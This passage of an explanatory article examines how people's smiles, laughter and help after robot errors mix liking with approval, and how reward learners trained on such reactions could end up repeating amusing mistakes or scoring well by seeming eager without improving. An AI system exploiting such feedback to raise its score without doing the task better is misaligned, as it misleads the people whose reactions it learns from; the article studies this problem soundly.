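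The same clip shows that a person can approve of a robot's decision but not its execution. The player moved the ball to the square that Epi had been reaching for, so she accepted its choice of move but corrected how it carried out the move. In another clip, a player left the ball where it was but treated Epi's empty-handed gesture as a legitimate turn, placing her own ball to block the line that Epi would have made. A single question about whether Epi had done well would have combined judgments of its strategy and its grip.

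The study is exploratory and relies on the researchers' interpretation of what they saw. They suggest that players may have expressed some of their sympathy for the benefit of the researcher who sat nearby and sometimes straightened the balls. Players were also unsure of the rules, and one asked, "should I help him?" They may have held back because they thought touching the ball would spoil the experiment, so a player who made no correction didn't necessarily approve.

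The Lund researchers were especially interested in who dealt with Epi's failures. Epi could not notice or repair them itself, so the player or the researcher had to. Some players kept helping despite visible discomfort, and they also did what the researchers call emotional labour, such as smiling to ease an awkward moment. Muravyov and Cila made a similar point about care-home staff. A questionnaire that measures only how pleasant the robot was would not record this work, and a kind person who had done much of it might still give the robot a high score.

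Smiles can also follow a success. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a field study of a coffee-making robot, included people who had seen the robot make a mistake on an earlier visit, such as failing to pick up a coffee capsule. When it later got the same step right, one person said, "oh it worked this time", and another leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up. About 43 per cent of repeat visitors reacted when an earlier error did not recur, but the study's percentages are consistent with as few as seven repeat visitors, so this figure is very uncertain. The thumbs up makes it fairly clear that the person was smiling in approval of what the robot did. A smile after a dropped ball could look much the same on camera, so a robot that learns from faces could confuse the two.

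The coffee robot's visitors also paid it less attention when they came back. About 71 per cent of those who returned stopped filming it, and 43 per cent disengaged by walking away, looking at their phones or reading consent forms. Their behaviour alone doesn't show whether they enjoyed the robot less once the novelty had gone or trusted it to make the coffee.

### Questions that measure approval

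The table compares how well questions from these studies, some of them slightly shortened, measure approval.

| Question | Where it comes from | What it mainly measures | Does it measure approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the robot friendly or unfriendly? | Godspeed scales | Liking | No |
| Is the robot competent or incompetent? | Godspeed scales | Belief about its ability | No |
| How satisfied were you with the robot? | Hamacher and colleagues | A mixture of enjoyment and results | Only indirectly |
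| How much would you trust the robot? | Hamacher and colleagues | Expected reliability | No |
| Would you like to interact with it again? | Saeki and Ueda | A mixture of liking and willingness to rely on it | No |
| How much did it help you accomplish the task? | Saeki and Ueda | Contribution to the result | Partly, but for the whole exchange |
| What would you change about the interaction? | Mirnig and colleagues | Whatever the person found wrong | Yes, if the answer names an action |

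Among the rating scales, the question about help comes closest to measuring approval of what the robot did, because it is about what the robot achieved. But a robot can do the right thing and fail through bad luck, or do something foolish and have the person rescue the result. People can point to a specific action when they answer the open question about changes, and seven people named the NAO's faulty behaviour. The people who didn't name it may have approved of the mistakes, forgotten them or thought something else was more important.

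It would be better to describe one action and ask whether the robot should repeat it. For the dropped pen, a researcher could ask, "Should the robot let go at the same moment next time?" The researcher could ask separately whether offering the pen was a good idea, since the visitor may have wanted it even though they didn't want it dropped. The researcher should also state the purpose of the interaction, because a visitor who came to be entertained might want to see the drop again but would probably say no if there were a form to sign.

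Even a precise question might not stop people from being generous to a robot they like. Researchers could measure that generosity by adapting Saeki and Ueda's method. They would show one group a charming robot dropping a pen and another group a plain robot dropping it in the same way, then ask both groups whether the robot should let go at that moment again. Any extra approval for the charming robot would show how much its charm had affected people's judgement of the action.

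## What a robot that learns from people's reactions should infer

A researcher can ask people whether a robot should let go of the pen at the same moment next time, but a robot at work usually gets only a laugh, a frown or nothing. A reward learner, a system that infers from people's feedback which actions are good and then does more of them, has to turn that laugh into a score. The laugh is implicit feedback, a reaction people give without intending to teach. The safest inference is that something noticeable happened. The laugh may even be evidence that the person doesn't want the robot to do the same thing again.

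### From feedback to scores

Some reward learners avoid much of this difficulty because people train them on purpose. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a person watches a program attempt a task and sends it positive or negative signals, for example by pressing buttons. The program predicts how much approval each action would earn in each situation and takes the action with the highest prediction. When a signal arrives, the program adjusts its predictions to reduce the error. If the trainer sends no signal, the program leaves its predictions unchanged, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

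The predicted scores don't have to be accurate as long as they put the actions in the right order. If the trainer would give one action 5 and another 2, a model that predicts 3 and 0 leads to the same choice. In tests on two tasks, people without technical training taught TAMER programs to perform well, and these programs needed fewer attempts than those that learned by themselves.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried to train a system using reactions from people who were not trying to teach it. Their 17 participants, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. It earned $6 for each passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and lost $5 for hitting a parked car. Participants' pay depended on these earnings, so the researchers could assume the participants wanted the taxi to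 do well. The researchers said only that they were recording reactions for research.

EMPATHIC has two stages. In the first, a neural network learns to predict from people's faces and head movements which of the three events has happened. The researchers already know the reward for each event, so the network can learn what expressions mean from examples, without a built-in rule that smiles are good. In the second, someone watches a program whose rewards are unknown, and the network's predictions take the place of those rewards.

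The researchers tried the second stage with ten new people. The taxi used their faces to update its estimate of what each object was worth, and in nine of the ten sessions it earned more than a taxi driving at random would have. The network also helped rank eight recordings of a robot arm sorting rubbish, using the faces of people from the first stage. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the true one, where 1 is perfect agreement.

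Smiles made up a large share of expressions in the taxi task, but they did not correlate strongly with good or bad events. Head nods tended to follow good events, and frowning eyebrows tended to follow bad ones. Cui and colleagues pointed out that several earlier systems had treated every smile as positive feedback. In one, Zadok and colleagues modelled how likely people were to smile during a task and steered a learning program towards behaviour that made smiles more likely. If people smile when a robot drops a pen, a robot trained this way might well learn to drop pens.

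*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) converted people's neural responses into rewards for a simulated robot arm that moved objects around obstacles. The arm learned about as well from these rewards as from detailed ones written by hand. Brain signals may be less misleading than polite smiles, but if they respond to surprise, a robot could still mistake a harmless surprise for an error.

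Much of the other research from 2025 and 2026 aims only to detect a robot's mistakes from people's reactions. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026) is the latest in a series of competitions on this problem. The previous round used 101 sessions in which 42 people worked with a social robot or a voice assistant. It had separate contests for detecting errors from the system's perspective and from the user's. This distinction is useful for a reward learner because a robot can malfunction without bothering anyone, or work as intended and still annoy someone.

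### The parts of a reaction

A simple model shows when a reaction misleads a reward learner:

reaction = approval of the action + liking for the robot + amusement at the event + noise

Noise covers everything unrelated to the robot, such as a message on the person's phone, and averages to zero over many reactions. The learner observes only the total. The table gives invented numbers for a robot that hands over pens in two ways.

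| Part of the average reaction | Robot waits for a firm grip | Robot lets go too early |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Liking | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Amusement | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Without the amusement, the totals would be 3.5 and 0.5, and the robot would correctly learn to wait. Liking does no harm here because it adds the same amount, 1.5, to both actions, so the difference stays at 3 points however much people like the robot. As in TAMER, only the order of the totals matters, and adding a constant to both doesn't change it.

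Only the early release amuses people, so the amusement doesn't cancel out when the learner compares scores. The learner therefore gives the early release the higher score, even though people disapprove of it. More data wouldn't help, because averaging removes noise but not the effect of amusement. A learner will prefer a mistake whenever the extra amusement adds more to the score than the loss of approval subtracts. In this example, amusement adds 4 points and the loss of approval subtracts 3.

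Even a constant liking for the robot cancels out only if the robot has tried both actions. Suppose nobody finds the drop funny and every untried action starts with a score of zero. A robot that begins with the early release gets 0.5, because liking outweighs disapproval. If it always picks the action with the highest score, it will keep dropping pens and never learn that waiting would score 3.5. Knox and Stone expected a good trainer to prevent this by punishing a bad action until its score fell below an alternative's, but people who are only reacting have no reason to do that.

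The pratfall effect would cause a further problem because a mistake would change how much a person likes the robot. Suppose a visitor likes the robot more after it drops a pen, and so reacts 0.4 points more favorably to each of its next ten actions. Many reinforcement learning programs score an action partly by the rewards that come later, so they could credit the drop with up to 4 extra points. TAMER avoids this error because it scores an action only by the feedback that comes shortly afterwards.

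Liking is most misleading when a designer uses it to compare whole policies, the rules that determine what a robot does in each situation. In the 2017 experiment by Mirnig and colleagues, the faulty robot scored 4.30 for likeability and the flawless one 3.93, so a designer who kept the policy with the higher rating would have chosen the faulty robot. Liking can't cancel out here because it is what the designer is comparing. If the difference is real, a larger experiment would only make the same choice more certain.

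That choice might be reasonable for a toy whose whole purpose is to be liked. For most other robots it would be a mistake.

### What one smile should change

A learner can also treat a smile as evidence about whether an action was good, instead of adding it to a score. The following example is invented. Before seeing any reaction, the robot puts the probability that its handover was good at 0.8. People smile after 30 per cent of good handovers and 70 per cent of bad ones, because the bad ones are funny. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the handover was good, given that the visitor smiled:

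(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The smile should make the robot less confident that the handover was good, but a good handover should still be more likely than a bad one, since most handovers are good and even good ones produce some smiles. If the designer had assumed the reverse rates, with smiles after 70 per cent of good handovers and 30 per cent of bad ones, the same smile would have raised the probability of a good handover to 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90.

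The gap grows with every further smile. The table assumes that several visitors independently smile at the same kind of handover.

| Smiles so far | Probability with the correct rates | Probability with the reversed rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.98 |

The two robots reach different conclusions from the same three smiles only because their designers made different assumptions about smiling. One has good reason to change its grip, while the other calculates that a problem is very unlikely. If people smiled equally often after good and bad handovers, a smile would leave the probability at 0.80 and the robot should ignore it. So a designer has to find out how often people smile in each case, and the answer may vary with the robot and the task.

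### How people react to real errors

Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016) tried to measure this in *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes*. They asked 11 people to teach a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance, one limb at a time. The robot copied what it saw, but the researchers had it make one obvious mistake, and it made others by accident. After each demonstration, the robot asked whether it had danced correctly, and the participant answered "affirmative" or "negative".

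The table shows how often participants showed each reaction while the robot danced. The last column is a rough calculation of how each reaction would change a robot's estimate of the probability that it had danced correctly, starting from 0.8. The calculation treats the averages as if they were probabilities.

| Reaction | Average per correct demonstration | Average per incorrect demonstration | Probability of a correct dance after the reaction |
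|---|---|---|---|
| Nod | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Smile | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Frown | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Scrunched eyebrows | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Head shake | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Participants smiled about twice as often when the robot got the dance wrong, which is close to the ratio in the invented example. A smile was almost as strong a sign of a mistake as a frown. Hayes and colleagues wrote that smiles and nods seemed common when the robot was right, but in their averages both were more common when it was wrong. Participants showed nearly every reaction more often during mistakes, so a reaction of any kind suggested a mistake, but only a head shake made it clear what the person thought.

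These numbers come from very few people, who differed greatly in how much they reacted. The most expressive participant produced over a fifth of all the reactions, while three hardly reacted even to mistakes they later reported. The researchers also counted reactions across all the moves for a limb, so a nod during a faulty demonstration may have been a response to a correct step before the mistake.

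*Signal or 'Noise'* (February 2026), a field study, recorded the reactions of 49 participants who ordered drinks from a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway, alone or in groups, with no researcher present. They reacted to 42 of the robot's 43 errors. Such reactions could help a robot notice its mistakes, but people also reacted to much else, including each other, passers-by and their phones.

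| Behaviour | Share of errors that drew it | Share of interactions with it outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because a reaction to an error typically lasted seconds, while an interaction lasted over five minutes. People had much more time to smile outside the errors, so the similar percentages don't show that smiling was equally likely at any given moment. Grimacing and helping are more informative, because nobody did either outside an error, even with the extra time. A robot would learn more by watching for a hand reaching in to move a cup than by watching for smiles.

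Timing is another difficulty. People took about 19 seconds on average to react after an error first became visible, though the delay varied widely. In the taxi task, most reactions began within four seconds of an event. A coffee robot that attributed each reaction to what it had done in the previous four seconds would often penalize or reward the wrong action.

Repeated errors made people less cheerful. Thirteen interactions contained more than one error, and in seven of them people made more negative remarks, such as jeering at the robot or predicting what it would drop next. Hayes and colleagues also noticed that some participants seemed amused by a first mistake but reacted negatively when it happened again.

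This suggests that a learner misled by laughter might correct itself. If people stop laughing after the second dropped pen, the early release will lose its extra score and the robot will go back to waiting. That could work for a robot used by one family. A robot at a reception desk meets new people all day, and each of them sees the drop for the first time, so the laughter might never fade. A robot would also have to drop several things before it learned to stop, which matters more if it is handing over hot coffee.

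A robot's manner can affect how its teachers see it. In *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers' perceptions*, Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) asked 167 people online to imagine that they had taught a robot a physical task and were now watching it practise. The researchers varied where the robot looked, how fast its arm moved and how it paused. These changes affected how confident and how eager to learn the robot seemed. The experiment didn't test the effect of errors or measure the feedback people would give. But if teachers are gentler with a robot that seems eager, it could get better scores by seeming eager without improving at the task.

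### When faces show too little

The remedies for these problems depend on how much a robot can read from a face, which may be very little in conversation. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) recorded 40 people in 240 conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot with a projected face. The robot sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant comments, or gave too much or too little information. After replying to each thing it said, participants pressed a button to show whether they thought it had made a mistake. Most earlier studies had instead relied on outside observers or assumed that people would notice scripted errors.

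The researchers trained several models to predict the button presses from video of people's faces. The best scored an area under the curve of 0.48. This measure is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen mistake a higher score than a randomly chosen normal exchange, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The same approach reached 0.78 on short clips of people who looked obviously confused, so the method could work. Participants in the conversations had noticed the mistakes but often hadn't shown it.

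People also could not tell from the faces whether there had been a mistake. Seventeen raters watched 20 silent clips, six of which contained a mistake, and on average judged 56 per cent of the clips correctly. Answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70 per cent, the same as the best rater.

This seems to conflict with the coffee robot results, where people reacted to almost every error. One likely reason is that a dropped capsule is visible and affects the person's drink, while an irrelevant remark about a recipe is easy to ignore. Participants in the recipe study also had a button for complaints, as Janssens and colleagues acknowledged, and may have seen no need to frown as well. Under either explanation, a robot can't assume that a person with a calm face approves of what it did.

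### Remedies

Researchers have tested parts of several remedies, mostly the parts that detect errors. They have done much less to test whether these remedies stop a reward learner from repeating mistakes that people enjoy.

| Remedy | Tested | Only proposed or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a reaction as a sign that something happened | A robot that paused after a reaction and checked with the person | Using this to decide which actions to repeat |
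| Ask about the action separately | Questions about whether a dance or a task had gone correctly | Asking about approval and liking separately, and learning only from approval |
| Use known task outcomes | Learning what faces mean from tasks with known rewards | Doing the same with mistakes that people find charming |
| Calibrate to each person | Detecting errors from reactions by the same person | A reward learner with a separate model for each person |

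A robot can use a person's reaction to decide when to ask whether something is wrong. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a robot arm that did this while people assembled a bench and packed boxes. Software monitored the person for changes in their face and for remarks that might be a response to an error. If it detected either while the arm was moving or within three seconds afterwards, the arm paused and the robot asked a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" The questions never mentioned an error, to avoid suggesting there was one. If the person answered that all was well, the robot temporarily became less sensitive to facial reactions.

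Half of the 28 participants used this system, and the other half used one that relied entirely on them to report errors. In the assembly task both systems caught every error, but the one that watched for reactions took an average of 9.0 seconds instead of 11.2. In the packing task it caught every error, while the other system caught 91.7 per cent. One participant hadn't planned to report a mistake because they doubted the robot could fix it, but did so when the robot asked.

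Those percentages count only the errors the system caught and ignore false alarms, which would be a nuisance if a robot stopped to ask a question every time somebody smiled. Participants mostly took unnecessary questions well, but they used the robot for only one session. In the assembly task, facial reactions and remarks led to only 38.5 per cent of the detections, and people reported the rest themselves. Still, this is the best-tested remedy, and it avoids the reaction model's main problem because the robot doesn't have to decide whether a laugh was good or bad.

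People's answers to a robot's questions can still mislead it. One of Stiber's participants felt uncomfortable telling the robot that it had done something wrong. One of Hayes's participants frowned, sighed and looked away during a demonstration, then told the robot that it had danced correctly. The question "Is everything going according to plan?" is also about the task, so a visitor who enjoyed the dropped pen might say yes. A reward learner needs to ask about the action instead, but no experiment appears to have tested whether this would stop it from repeating a mistake that people liked.

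Measuring an outcome directly means the robot doesn't have to rely on people reacting honestly. If a sensor shows that the pen hit the floor, the robot can score the handover as a failure however much the visitor laughed. This is the simplest solution when the designer knows what the robot is meant to achieve and can measure whether it did. Reactions are most useful when success can't be measured this way, for example in judging whether a joke was welcome.

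EMPATHIC used known outcomes to learn what people's reactions mean, then applied that knowledge elsewhere. Its participants lost money when the taxi crashed, so they had little reason to find crashes endearing. A network trained on their facial reactions could misread people who have nothing at stake and are enjoying a clumsy robot. To prepare the network for such people, researchers would have to include funny, harmless mistakes in the training data and label them as mistakes.

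It makes sense for a robot to calibrate to each person because people differ so much in how they react. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) filmed bystanders' faces from below with a camera worn around the neck to detect robot errors. Their model worked especially well on new data from people it had already learned from. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) also reports success across different interactions with the same person, but does not test the models on people they had not learned from. Cui and colleagues expected a personal version of EMPATHIC to work better than a general one, but they did not build the personal version.

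Personal calibration needs examples from each person labeled with the correct answers, which the robot would have to get by asking or from known outcomes. *RFM-HRI* (2026) offers a way to collect these examples for research. People looked for items in a simulated medical emergency with help from a robotic cart that sometimes failed, then watched recordings of themselves and reported on their reactions. Such reports could show which smiles were amusement and which were approval, but few people would want to review a video of every encounter with a robot at home.

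A robot could also use the situation to interpret a reaction. Stiber and colleagues' system did this in a limited way by checking whether the arm had just moved. *Signal or 'Noise'* suggests other methods, for example using gaze to work out what a person is reacting to, or giving more weight to a reaction that several people in a group share. Both ideas remain proposals, and the second could backfire when a mistake is funny, because a whole group often laughs together.

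A wrong interpretation can also offend people. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a robot used an AI model to read people's reactions to its failure and adapted its apology to them. Participants strongly preferred this to the alternative, but when the robot misread their emotions, some who had worked with robots before found it disrespectful or patronising. Even a well-judged apology did not make up for the trust lost through the failure. A robot that is unsure why someone laughed would do better to pick up the pen and ask why.
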